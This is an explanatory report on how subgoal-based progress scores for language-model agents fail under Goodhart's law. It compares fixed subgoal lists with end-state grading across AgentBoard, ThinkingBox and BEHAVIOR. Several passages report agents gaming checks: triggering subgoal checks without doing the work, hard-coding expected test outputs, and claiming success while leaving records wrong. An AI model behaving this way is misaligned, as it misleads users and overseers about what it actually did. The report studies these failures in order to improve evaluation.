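# Goodhart-style problems in measuring the subgoal progress of language-model agents

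## What subgoal progress measures, and how a measure can fail

A language-model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. The software describes the surroundings to the model, carries out the action the model picks, returns the result, and repeats this until the attempt ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the software together. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a text adventure game, a website, a desktop computer, or a real or simulated kitchen. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed and did, in order, during one attempt.

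Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task, but it tells agents apart poorly when nearly all of them fail. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nineteen language models on nine kinds of task, including twenty short quests in text adventure games. Thirteen of the models finished none of the quests, so they all had a success rate of 0%. Partial credit separated them, with scores ranging from 0% for the weakest to 20.4% for Claude 2.

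Those models are long obsolete, and on simple household tasks the difficulty has mostly gone away. In ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent explores through text, GPT-4 completed 43.3% of tasks in the *AgentBoard* tests. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% for a trained model with only seven billion parameters. But scores are low again on newer, harder benchmarks. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot systems on simulated jobs in which the result of each action decides what to do next, and the best system succeeded 12.0% of the time. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 desktop-computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. At its release in June, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, and no model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. (The leaderboard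 site Steel.dev has since listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, though on modified tasks and grading.) XLANG Lab gives partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring treats an agent that got nowhere the same as one that did most of the work and missed a final check.

### Counting subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate condition that a benchmark's authors expect an agent to meet on the way to the goal. The simplest progress rate is *m/K*, where *K* is the number of subgoals listed and *m* is the number the agent meets.

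Take an ALFWorld task from *AgentBoard*: put a clean egg in the microwave. The authors list four subgoals, so each is worth a quarter.

| What the agent does | Subgoal met | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|
| Looks around the kitchen | none | 0 |
| Opens the fridge and sees an egg | open fridge | 0.25 |
| Takes the egg out | take egg | 0.50 |
| Washes it in the sink | clean egg | 0.75 |
| Puts it in the microwave | place egg | 1 |

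An agent earns nothing for walking across the room or looking in the wrong drawer. The scoring software detects the first three subgoals by matching patterns in the text the environment returns. The last subgoal is the signal ALFWorld sends when the whole task is complete, so an agent cannot reach 1 without succeeding, but it can reach 0.75 and still fail. This is called a high-progress failure, and many more appear in this report.

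A score of 0.75 means that three of the four listed conditions came true. It doesn't measure the share of the work done, since opening a fridge takes one action and finding the right fridge, cupboard or shelf can take a dozen. It also doesn't measure the chance of finishing. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent at release had an average partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, defines a completed task as one where every checkpoint passes, so each completed task contributes 100% to that average. The failed attempts therefore averaged about 43%, though none of them would have given a user a finished job.

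The same attempt can also earn different scores under different counting rules. Suppose the agent forgets to wash the egg and puts it in the microwave dirty. *PAIR* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, has two partial scores. One is the share of subtasks whose condition held at some point, in any order, so the agent gets 0.75 for opening, taking and placing. The other stops counting at the first subtask the agent missed, which gives 0.50. (*AgentBoard* would also give 0.50 here, because ALFWorld never sends its success signal for a dirty egg.) Some benchmarks weight the checks unequally, as *ClawForge* (2026) does for command-line tasks. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests real robots, takes off half a point for every retry, so a clumsy robot can finish the job with a very low progress score. Penalizing retries is sensible, but the score then no longer measures distance to the goal.

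### Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants to know. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

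*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes this more precise. It uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. If the proxy is *M = G + noise*, where *G* is the true goal, cases with a high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and noise that raised *M*. If both parts follow a bell curve and the noise varies as much as the goal does, an agent that scores 20 points above average is, in expectation, only 10 points better than average. The top agent on a subgoal leaderboard is therefore probably good, but its score is probably also inflated by the particular subgoals on the list. Ambiguous tasks make this worse because, as Anthropic warns, ambiguity in a task adds noise to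 the score.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when errors follow a bell curve, but that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scorers when very large errors are common enough. A progress rate cannot go above 1, which rules out errors of unlimited size, so the milder case is probably the better guide here. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian statistics can shrink an inflated score back towards the average. Shrinking corrects the estimate, but it cannot identify which of two agents with equal scores was lucky.

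The extremal variant appears when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Ma and colleagues checked their progress rate against human judgement on attempts by three models of the GPT-4 era. That check is good evidence about similar agents, but weak evidence about an agent picked from thousands for its high progress, which might meet the first three subgoals every time and never the fourth.

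Choosing among existing agents is enough to produce either of those effects. The causal variant requires someone to act on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but making answers longer does not make them informative. In the kitchen example, agents that open the fridge may finish more often because they have understood the task. Training an agent to open fridges raises its score without giving it that understanding.

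In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims makes the measure fail. That party might be a company that tunes its agent to the listed subgoals to gain a leaderboard position, or it might be the agent itself, if it learns to trigger the check for a subgoal without doing the work. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this variant because the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Four years later, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) described coding agents that write the expected test outputs directly into their programs.

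The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional variant does not resemble what the original law described. The second objection has some merit, because in the regressional case the noise was in the score all along and selection only makes it matter, whereas in the other three variants a relationship between score and goal that used to hold breaks down.

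### Labels that start out wrong

A progress label, the number that marks how far along a given state is, can be wrong even before anyone optimises for it. Such a label lacks validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for the claims people make from it.

*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot control models on factory tasks, such as moving parts from a conveyor belt into slots. Each model made 360 attempts, and every attempt failed. One of the two partial scores was still between 11.2% and 12.5% for all five models. Four of the five had moved essentially no parts to where they belonged. Their credit came from parts that were already in the right place at the start and that the robot had not knocked out. Sung and colleagues included those parts to penalise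 a robot that disturbs finished work, and they report a separate score for parts actually moved. It would be a mistake to read the 12% as progress, because a robot arm that never switched on would have kept all the credit for the parts already in place.

Ordinary mistakes have the same effect on a smaller scale. Ma and colleagues inspected a small sample of their own hand-written labels, found errors in 10% of the ALFWorld environments and 25% of the text-adventure ones, and corrected them. XLANG Lab audits its tasks for both undeserved credit and wrongly withheld credit. In one of its examples, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a driving route passes if the checker looks only at the waypoints.

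Success rates can have this fault too, so it is not in itself a reason to reject partial credit. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed search order plus one observed fact per container is enough to solve ALFWorld, so a 96% success rate there may be weaker evidence of perception and planning than it seems.

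Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law concerns a label that was adequate but stopped being so because people used it to select or train agents. *ProCredit* (2026), for example, already turns progress checks into a training reward. Evaluators can find a label that was invalid from the start by closely inspecting attempts by agents that nobody has tuned to the score. This inspection cannot rule out a Goodhart effect, which appears only after selection or training, so evaluators need to compare the score with the real goal again afterwards.

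The first fault makes the second easier. Wang and colleagues describe a proxy as a lossy compression of what people want, one that gives the same score to behaviours of very different worth. Optimisation then pushes agents towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest. Among the factory robots, two of the models that moved nothing scored 12.2% and 11.2%, and the difference came almost entirely from how many finished parts each left alone. A developer who chose between the two by this score would pick the one that interfered less, and a developer who trained on the score could raise it considerably by teaching the arm to keep still.

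Researchers disagree about how to score an agent's progress. Some, including Ma and colleagues, defend a fixed list of subgoals that people write and check in advance, so that every agent is scored on the same ones. Others would grade only the end state, arguing that the user asked for a clean egg in the microwave, not an open fridge. A third group would keep partial credit but extend it to every valid route. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the household benchmark BEHAVIOR does this by taking the best match over all the valid ways to satisfy the goal. A fourth group would have a judge, a model that reads the attempt, decide how far the agent got. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes several versions of this approach.

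## The case for a fixed list of subgoals

The argument for a fixed list is mostly practical. People write down a task's subgoals once, and a short program can then score any attempt by any agent. Ma and colleagues built *AgentBoard* this way, with 1,013 tasks. Scoring takes almost no work because nobody has to read the attempts, and the same attempt always gets the same score.

Partial credit tells weak agents apart and depends less on formalities than a success rate does. CodeLlama-34b, for example, often failed tool-use tasks because it never issued the "finish" command, which a progress rate penalizes less.

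An agent's results can vary even when the scoring rule is repeatable. Ma and colleagues estimated this variation for GPT-4. In ALFWorld, its progress rate was 69.1%, give or take 11.6 points, and its success rate was 46.3%, give or take 20.3. The progress rate, which gives partial credit, was the steadier measure there. In Jericho, the set of twenty text adventures, the success rate was slightly steadier, with a margin of 10.4 points compared with 12.9 for progress.

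### How the formula works

An agent's progress rate at step *t*, written *rₜ*, comes from one of two formulas. Some tasks let software compare the current state of the environment directly with the desired one. For those, the formula is

*rₜ* = max *f*(*sᵢ*, *g*), over all steps *i* from 0 to *t*

Here *sᵢ* is the state at step *i*, *g* is the goal state, and *f* is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Because of the maximum, the agent keeps its best score so far.

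Ma and colleagues use this version for web tasks, spreadsheets and planning puzzles. In the puzzle Blocksworld, an agent restacks blocks, and *f* is the share of goal conditions that hold. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table. If both blocks start on the table, one of the two conditions already holds, so *f* is 0.5 before the agent does anything. Ma and colleagues say that progress starts at 0, but the maximum in their formula includes the starting state, so the agent gets credit for that condition. The factory robots also got credit for parts that were already in place.

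Direct comparison works badly when a half-finished task does not look much like a finished one. An adventurer who has found the living room is closer to the trap door under it, but nothing about the trap door has changed yet. For these tasks people write a list, and the formula becomes

*rₜ* = max (1/*K*) Σ *f*(*sᵢ*, *gₖ*), over all steps *i* from 0 to *t*

The sum runs over the *K* subgoals on the list, and *gₖ* is one of them. The value of *f* is now 1 if a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text, matches the environment's output, and 0 otherwise. One pattern in the egg task is "You pick up the egg" followed by any number, so the agent gets a quarter of the full score when the environment prints "You pick up the egg 1".

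A pattern can be looser than the subgoal it stands for. Ma and colleagues describe the first subgoal of the egg task as opening the fridge, but the pattern matches any message in which the agent sees an egg, even if the egg is on the countertop. This improves on the written subgoal because the agent gets credit wherever it finds the egg.

Patterns can also be too coarse. For the task "put two soapbar in garbagecan", three patterns, each worth a quarter of the score, match seeing a soap bar, picking one up and putting one in the can. The last quarter comes from the environment's success signal. An agent that has thrown away one of the two bars therefore scores 0.75, though most people would call the job half done.

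### How credit accumulates, and what the maximum hides

Read literally, the formula for lists counts how many subgoals each state satisfies and takes the highest count. But most of the patterns look for a message that appears once, and the message about picking up the egg is gone by the time the agent washes it. If a state were only the latest message, the agent's score would stay at 0.25 almost to the end.

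The conference slides by Ma and colleagues show that the score does not work that way. They follow an agent whose task is to put a clean bowl in the fridge:

| Action | Progress rate |
|---|---|
| Goes to the countertop, where the bowl is | 0.25 |
| Picks up the bowl | 0.50 |
| Goes to the sink | 0.50 |
| Washes the bowl | 0.75 |
| Puts it in the fridge | 1 |

So matches accumulate. Once the agent has met a subgoal, it keeps the credit for the rest of the attempt.

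This means the score doesn't fall when an agent does damage. Suppose an agent washes the egg, reaches 0.75, drops the egg in the garbage can and gives up. It keeps 0.75, the same score as an agent that ran out of steps in front of the microwave while holding the clean egg. The similarity version has the same flaw. An agent that fills in three quarters of a spreadsheet correctly and then overwrites it all with nonsense also keeps 0.75. A ruined egg in a simulated kitchen harms no one, but the owner of a real spreadsheet would care a lot whether the agent had left the work unfinished or destroyed it.

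There is still a decent reason to use the maximum. Some tasks can't be finished without undoing something. In Blocksworld, a block may already be in its final position but sit on top of one that has to move, so the agent must take it off and put it back later. If the score could fall, it would fall on this correct move. The maximum shows how far an agent ever got, which helps developers see where agents get stuck.

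Evaluators could report the final value next to the maximum. This is easy for the similarity version, because the software already computes *f* at every step. It is harder for lists, because the pattern "You clean the egg" detects that the egg was cleaned, but no pattern on the list detects that it was later put in the garbage. The benchmark would need a second set of checks of the kitchen's final state.

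### Editing tasks until one list fits

A single list is only fair if every way of doing the task passes through the same subgoals. Many tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a school science lab, did not meet that condition. An agent told to vaporize a liquid could use a stove or a blast furnace, and an agent that chose the furnace would miss any subgoal involving the stove. Ma and colleagues solved this by changing the instruction to "vaporize liquid with a stove." They edited 36 of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks this way, as well as 4 of the 112 tasks in BabyAI, where an agent moves around a grid of rooms looking for objects. They also relabelled ScienceWorld's subgoals.

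*AgentBoard* describes the edits as affecting less than 5% of all problems, which is correct, since 40 of the 1,013 tasks is about 4%. But 556 of the 1,013 belong to WebShop, WebArena and the planning puzzles, which need no list of subgoals because software compares the agent's state with a target. Among the remaining tasks, nearly all of which have lists, about 9% were edited. In ScienceWorld, which gives agents the most freedom in how to do things, 40% were. Ambiguity was rare in *AgentBoard* partly because most of its tasks were simple or did not use lists.

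The count also leaves out changes that Ma and colleagues made for other reasons. The Jericho adventures originally had no fixed goal, and getting the full score took 50 to 300 steps. The team gave each game a new goal that an agent could reach within 15 subgoals. In *Zork I*, for example, the agent only has to find the way into the dungeon, which takes eight steps, and no longer has to explore it for treasure. They made this change to fit the games into the limited memory of models at the time, but there are probably also fewer ways to reach a short goal.

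Tool-Query, a set of database questions about films, weather and research papers, uses an environment designed to rule out alternative routes. No available action can do another's job, so each question has one set of actions that gets the answer, and the output of each of those actions becomes a subgoal. The questions were also chosen so that models of the time could not answer them from memory, and an answer counts only if the agent looked it up. This is the cleanest way to justify a fixed list, because there is only one route to each answer. But it is hard to apply outside a purpose-built environment. On the real web, an agent could find a film's release date on any of hundreds of pages.

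Ma and colleagues argue that a single list of subgoals doesn't force every agent down a single path, because different trajectories can meet the same subgoals. In one BabyAI task, an agent must go to a red ball that is behind it. It can turn right and walk to the ball, or it can move forward, visit a grey box, move forward again, turn right and then walk to the ball. Either way, it meets the two subgoals of finding the ball and reaching it, and gets full credit.

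This is a good answer for detours. Wandering around, checking the wrong cupboard and going back for a forgotten object are much of what agents do in these environments, and scoring by a fixed list penalizes none of it. But a detour still passes through the same subgoals, whereas the blast furnace route skips one, so scoring by the list would have denied credit to an agent that took it. Ma and colleagues clearly knew this, or they would have had no reason to edit the task.

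The labels are fair to agents on the edited tasks, because if the instruction is to use a stove, an agent that uses a furnace has not followed it. Ma and colleagues add that the edits leave the difficulty unchanged and serve only to make annotation convenient. That is harder to accept, because when the instruction names the stove, the agent knows what to look for and can't use the furnace even when it is nearer. An agent that is good at finding its own methods loses a chance to show it. The scores are therefore good evidence about agents that have been told how to do a task, but weaker evidence about agents that have to work it out.

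Writing the lists took a lot of care. For several of the environments, a graduate student played through the tasks in a special interface and recorded the observations necessary for success. Other annotators then replayed tasks while the interface showed the score after each step, and they discussed any score that seemed unreasonable. Ma and colleagues admit that longer tasks take more work to annotate, and that annotators' judgements are subjective enough to need repeated checking. They considered having language models write the lists, but the models of 2024 were not good enough at the tasks. Current models probably are good enough at simple household tasks, though a model that can do a task in only one way will still write a list for only that way.

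### The comparison with human judgement

Ma and colleagues tested whether their automatic scores match human judgments of progress. They collected 60 trajectories for each of eight kinds of task from three models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four raters read each trajectory and rated its progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between the average human rating and the automatic score was above 0.95 on every kind of task, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The raters also agreed well with one another.

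This is evidence that the progress rate is not arbitrary, and many benchmarks offer less. But the four raters had co-written the paper, so they knew how the lists worked, even though they couldn't see the automatic scores. The rating scale also has the same steps as a list of four subgoals. Someone who has been dividing household tasks into four parts will probably rate the egg task in quarters too, with the divisions in the same places.

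A high correlation can also come mostly from the attempts that are easiest to score. Suppose that out of 60 attempts, 20 get nowhere, 20 succeed and 20 end somewhere in between. The raters and the formula agree perfectly on the first 40. On the other 20, both give scores of 25%, 50% and 75% equally often, but their scores are unrelated. The overall correlation is still 0.92. A result above 0.95 does suggest some agreement about the half-finished attempts, but a correlation calculated on those alone would have been more informative, because they are the ones that partial credit is meant to measure.

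Correlation also ignores scale. If raters had given every attempt half its automatic score, the correlation would have been 1. So the study supports the claim that an attempt scoring 0.75 usually got further than one scoring 0.5, but gives less support to the idea that 0.75 means three quarters of the way.

The biggest limitation is that the raters only saw tasks that already had a single list of subgoals. No rater had to judge the progress of an agent that had put the liquid in a blast furnace when the list expected a stove. People would be most likely to disagree with the formula, and perhaps with each other, in cases like this. A proper test would use the original ScienceWorld instructions, attempts by both methods, and raters who had never seen the lists.

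### Measures built on the progress rate

Other researchers have since reused the formula and the labels, often to measure things that Ma and colleagues did not set out to measure. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, studied agents that get stuck in loops, and tested ways of making them give up sooner. They took over the progress rate and added two measures of their own:

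- **Redundancy steps** are the steps an agent takes after the last one that met a new subgoal.
- **Progress degradation** is the progress rate without early stopping minus the progress rate with it, or zero if that difference is negative.

If an agent meets three of four subgoals, then takes five more steps and fails, Lu and colleagues count those five steps as redundant. But in the egg task, those steps could include finding and opening the microwave, which is necessary but earns no credit on the list. Any useful work that the list leaves out looks like waste, so a developer who tuned an agent to reduce redundancy might teach it to quit just before the end.

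Progress degradation has a different flaw, which is that it counts only the tasks that went worse with early stopping. When Lu and colleagues combined their two stopping methods in an agent built on Llama3.1-8B, its average progress in BabyAI rose from 54.6% to 57.3%, yet progress degradation was 6.6 points. Both figures can be right, but the second makes noise look like harm. If a faulty label or chance lowers one run's score, the drop counts as degradation, and a lucky run on another task can't offset it.

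The running maximum makes early stopping look even worse. Stopping early is a good decision if the agent would otherwise have gone on to ruin its work, but the run without early stopping keeps its highest score, so the comparison shows no benefit. The maximum also complicates comparisons between papers that allow different numbers of steps, because extra steps can raise the score but never lower it. Lu and colleagues allowed agents 40 steps, and Ma and colleagues allowed up to 30.

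Lu and colleagues used the edited labels as given, but still suspected them of being ambiguous. Early stopping saved less effort in the games than in the household and science tasks, and one explanation they offer is "ambiguous subgoal definitions", which let several strategies work and make progress harder to measure consistently. This explanation fits the Jericho adventures better than the planning puzzles, which Ma and colleagues score against the goal state.

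*SkillGen* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2025) depends more heavily on the labels. It measures the area under the progress curve, which rewards an agent for making progress early as well as for how much it makes. This area can include errors that don't affect the final progress rate. For example, an agent might meet a subgoal at step 5 of a 20-step attempt, but the pattern fails to match, and the agent completes the task at step 20. If completion sets the progress rate to 1, as Ma and colleagues describe, the final score is unaffected. But the curve was 0.25 too low for 15 of the 20 steps, so if the area is the average progress per step, it is about 0.19 too low.

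Ding and colleagues also use the labels to improve the agent. Their method, SkillGen, has a language model make several attempts at a set of practice tasks and discards the attempts that made no progress. It works out which actions tend to come before a rise in the progress rate. Because the labels reward so few steps, the method gives some of the credit for a rewarded step to the steps that led to it, such as walking to the microwave and opening it before heating an apple. Finally, it adds the most valuable actions to the agent's prompt, together with the short sequence of actions that gained the most progress.

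The same labels therefore help determine what the agent sees and are then used to grade its performance. Ding and colleagues guard against misleading results by testing on different tasks from the ones used for practice and by reporting success rates as well as progress. With Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, SkillGen completed 55.2% of tasks, against 22.4% for the best competing method.

They also ran SkillGen without the subgoal labels, so it learned only from fully successful attempts. This gives a rough idea of what the labels add. On average, across three models and three environments, the labels raised the progress rate by 9.5 points and the success rate by 4.9. In BabyAI with Qwen2.5-7B, progress rose by 6.8 points but success fell by 0.9.

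The gap between 9.5 and 4.9 doesn't prove a Goodhart effect. An agent that learns to do the first half of a hard task makes real progress without completing it, and the version without labels also had fewer attempts to learn from. But the labels improved the score they define more than the number of finished tasks, and the progress rates alone would not have shown this.

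## The case for grading only the end state

When a person asks an agent to put a clean egg in the microwave, which cupboard the agent searched first and whether it opened the fridge matter only if they affect the result. Some evaluators therefore ignore the route and check the state of the kitchen, the database or the files after the agent has stopped. In ScienceWorld, this kind of check would pass an agent that vaporized the liquid in a blast furnace, and nobody would have to rewrite the task to mention a stove.

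Two companies that build agents, Anthropic and Microsoft, advise developers to grade an agent's outcome rather than the steps it took. Anthropic warns against the common instinct to test whether an agent called certain tools in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. Microsoft gives its advice under the heading "Test outcomes, not trajectories" in *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*.

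ThinkingBox is Microsoft's software for testing agents on office work. In one task, a customer asks a travel company's agent for a hotel room away from elevators and ice machines. The agent passes if the request appears in the booking record and the support ticket shows the right resolution. It fails if it tells the customer it has added the request but leaves the field empty. Microsoft contrasts this check with a test that expects four tool calls in a fixed order: look up the booking, look up the customer, change the booking, update the ticket. That test would fail an agent that read the ticket first or skipped the unnecessary customer lookup.

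### All or nothing

The benchmark built on ThinkingBox has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe how it scores them. Every attempt at a task starts from the same records, and a second language model plays the customer, who gives some of the details only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, the software works out what changed in the records and runs a set of *m* checks. The verdict is

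*V* = *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *cₘ*

Each *c* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failed check makes the verdict 0. In 30 of the tasks, some checks also cover the agent's final reply, for example, whether it told the customer that a quiet room is not guaranteed.

Some end-state checks test for changes the agent should not have made, such as an edit to another customer's order. A similar check of the kitchen's final state would fail an agent that washes an egg and then throws it away. That agent still scores 0.75 in *AgentBoard*.

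All-or-nothing scoring suits this kind of work because a refund to the wrong account is a failure even if most of the steps were right. In about 10% of failures, averaged across fourteen models, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. Giving credit for each plausible tool call could make those attempts look like near misses.

Pass-or-fail grading also makes it easy to measure how reliable an agent is, which a company choosing one to handle refunds would want to know. Li, Ko and colleagues ran every task twenty times with each model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 passed similar shares of attempts, 66.5% and 65.4%. But Claude Opus 5 passed all twenty attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4, according to Microsoft, did so on only 25.3%.

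Pass-or-fail grades can be enough to train an agent. A common argument for partial credit is that agents need it to learn, since a model that always fails gets no signal from pass or fail. But when Li, Ko and colleagues trained models using the outcome verdict as the reward, the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Qwen3.8-27B already passed half its attempts before this training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, trained with a lighter method, rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. These results are weaker evidence about tasks that an agent almost never completes.

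ThinkingBox lets agents take many routes but accepts fewer results. One version of the end-state test compares a hash of the whole database with a hash of the expected one, so the agent fails if there is any difference. This is reasonable when company policy determines what the database should contain, but it would be a poor way to grade "tidy the living room," which has many acceptable results. Li, Ko and colleagues also removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that software could not verify, much as Ma and colleagues edited theirs. Checking only the end state removes ambiguity about routes, but someone still has to choose tasks with clear results.

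An end-state check can also pass an agent that worked badly and got lucky. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) identify grading only final outputs as a main limitation of existing agent benchmarks.

### Counting the conditions that hold at the end

Pass-or-fail grading is often too coarse to rank agents that mostly fail. Evaluators can give partial credit and still grade only the end state by scoring the share of goal conditions that are true when the agent stops. Goal conditions are the facts that must hold in the final state for the task to be complete.

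ALFRED, a simulated household benchmark from 2020, reported this share as "goal-condition success" alongside the strict success rate. (ALFWorld is a text version of ALFRED.) One of its tasks is to put a hot slice of potato on the counter, which has four conditions:

1. A potato is sliced.
2. A slice is hot.
3. A slice is on the counter.
4. The slice on the counter is also the hot one.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 0.5.

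The BEHAVIOR challenge, a yearly competition for robots in simulated houses, also ranks teams by the end state. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines the 2026 score, called *Q*, as the fraction of goal conditions that hold at the end of an attempt, averaged over 100 tasks. A robot that undoes its own work loses the credit for it, because the score uses the end of the attempt and not its best moment. The conditions come from the task's formal definition, so nobody has to play through the task and write down subgoals.

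Grading only the end state also lets very different systems compete on the same terms. Teams in the 2026 challenge could use any method and even bring their own robot, as long as the simulator supported it. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, trained a model on 20,000 human demonstrations and came second. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, had a coding agent practise in the simulator and write its own control programs, without any demonstrations of the actions. They report beating the previous best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, the set of household activities behind the challenge, by 38.3 points. A check of the room at the end would credit that agent's successes however it achieved them, whereas a list of subgoals taken from human demonstrations might have missed its methods.

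Scores have risen quickly. The table below gives results for the 2025 winner, from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and for three systems from 2026: the second-placed entry, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), and the ninth-placed entry, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). The last column gives the average score of the failed attempts, which follows from the two published figures because a completed task has a *Q* of 1.

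| System | *Q* | Success rate | Average *Q* of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, held-out test | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| He and colleagues, held-out test | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, public test | 0.641 | 45.4% | 0.34 |
| *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, public test | 0.446 | 27.3% | 0.24 |

The 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable, because the 2026 challenge had twice as many tasks and a shorter time limit (1.5 times the average human time, down from 2). But the ninth-placed team reports that its *Q* on the fifty tasks from 2025 rose from 0.260 to 0.371, so easier new tasks do not fully explain the improvement.

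The last column shows why *Q* should be reported with a success rate. In failed attempts, the robots in the two best systems ended with about a third of the conditions true, on average. The two measures can also rank systems differently. On the 2025 public test, the eventual winner had a *Q* of 0.261 and completed 11.2% of tasks, while the runner-up had a *Q* of 0.183 and completed 14.4%.

Many benchmarks report both task success and a progress score. *Mind2Act World* reports both because a progress score alone can reward work that never completes the task, and it gives an attempt the full score only if the attempt succeeds. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, counts a task as a success only when every check passes, and reports the share of passed checks separately.

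### One goal can have thousands of end states

Counting how many goal conditions are met would be unfair if the goal required one exact arrangement of objects. BEHAVIOR avoids this by using quantifiers, such as "all" and "some," in its goals. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Call for participation* describes a gift-basket task in which all the candles must end up inside the baskets, but the goal does not specify which candle goes in which basket.

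Suppose each of four baskets needs one of four candles. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. If each basket also needs one of four cheeses, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways, and adding four boxes of cookies makes 13,824. Software can list these arrangements by replacing each quantifier in the goal with particular objects. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) reports an average of 6.7 grounded goals (conditions about particular objects) per BEHAVIOR task and 4,164.4 goal options (alternative sets of conditions that would each satisfy the goal). A few tasks with many interchangeable objects probably account for much of the second average.

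The 2025 version of *Q* compares the final state with every option and uses the best match. If *G₁*, *G₂* and so on are the options and *s* is the final state, then

*Q* = max over *j* of (conditions in *Gⱼ* that are true in *s*) / (conditions in *Gⱼ*)

A task might require a robot to put one candle in each of two baskets. The robot can put candle A in basket 1 and candle B in basket 2, or the other way round. If it puts candle A in basket 2 and then stops, it scores 0 against the first option and 0.5 against the second, so its *Q* is the higher score, 0.5. If it puts both candles in basket 1, its *Q* is also 0.5, because each option has one candle there. A fixed list that required candle A in basket 1 would have given the robot 0 in the first case.

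Grading only the end state allows for much of the variety in how people do household tasks, without anyone having to list the different methods. But whoever writes the goal has to separate the result from the steps, which is easy to get wrong. When Li, Zhao and colleagues asked language models to turn instructions into formal goals, the models sometimes included intermediate steps. One goal for "drinking water" required the freezer to be open, though someone who wants a drink probably doesn't want it left open afterwards.

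A goal condition also covers only what it includes. A robot that puts every candle in its basket but knocks over a lamp on the way can still have a *Q* of 1. ThinkingBox can catch similar unintended changes because it compares records before and after, but this is much harder in a house, where a robot can't cook dinner without moving dozens of things.

Sometimes people care how an agent reaches the end state. Li, Zhao and colleagues allow goals with a time order, such as cleaning all the dishes before cooking, and a photograph of the finished kitchen could not show whether the agent followed that order. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, defines progress as the share of goal conditions met, but it has to include some conditions about the process. If the job is to inspect a container, one condition is that the agent properly looked inside. An end-state check can handle these cases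 only by recording the event as part of the state, so strict end-state grading works best when the user doesn't care about the method.

### When the right move earns nothing

The share of goal conditions an agent has met measures how much of the requested result exists, but it can be a very poor measure of how close the agent is to finishing. One example is the Sussman anomaly, a small puzzle that the computer scientist Gerald Sussman studied in the 1970s, when many planning programs tried to achieve the parts of a goal one at a time.

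Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal has two conditions: A is on B, and B is on C. An agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

| Moves made so far | Share of goal conditions | Fewest moves left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| B onto C | 0.5 | 4 |
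| C to the table, A onto B | 0.5 | 3 |
| C to the table, B onto C | 0.5 | 1 |

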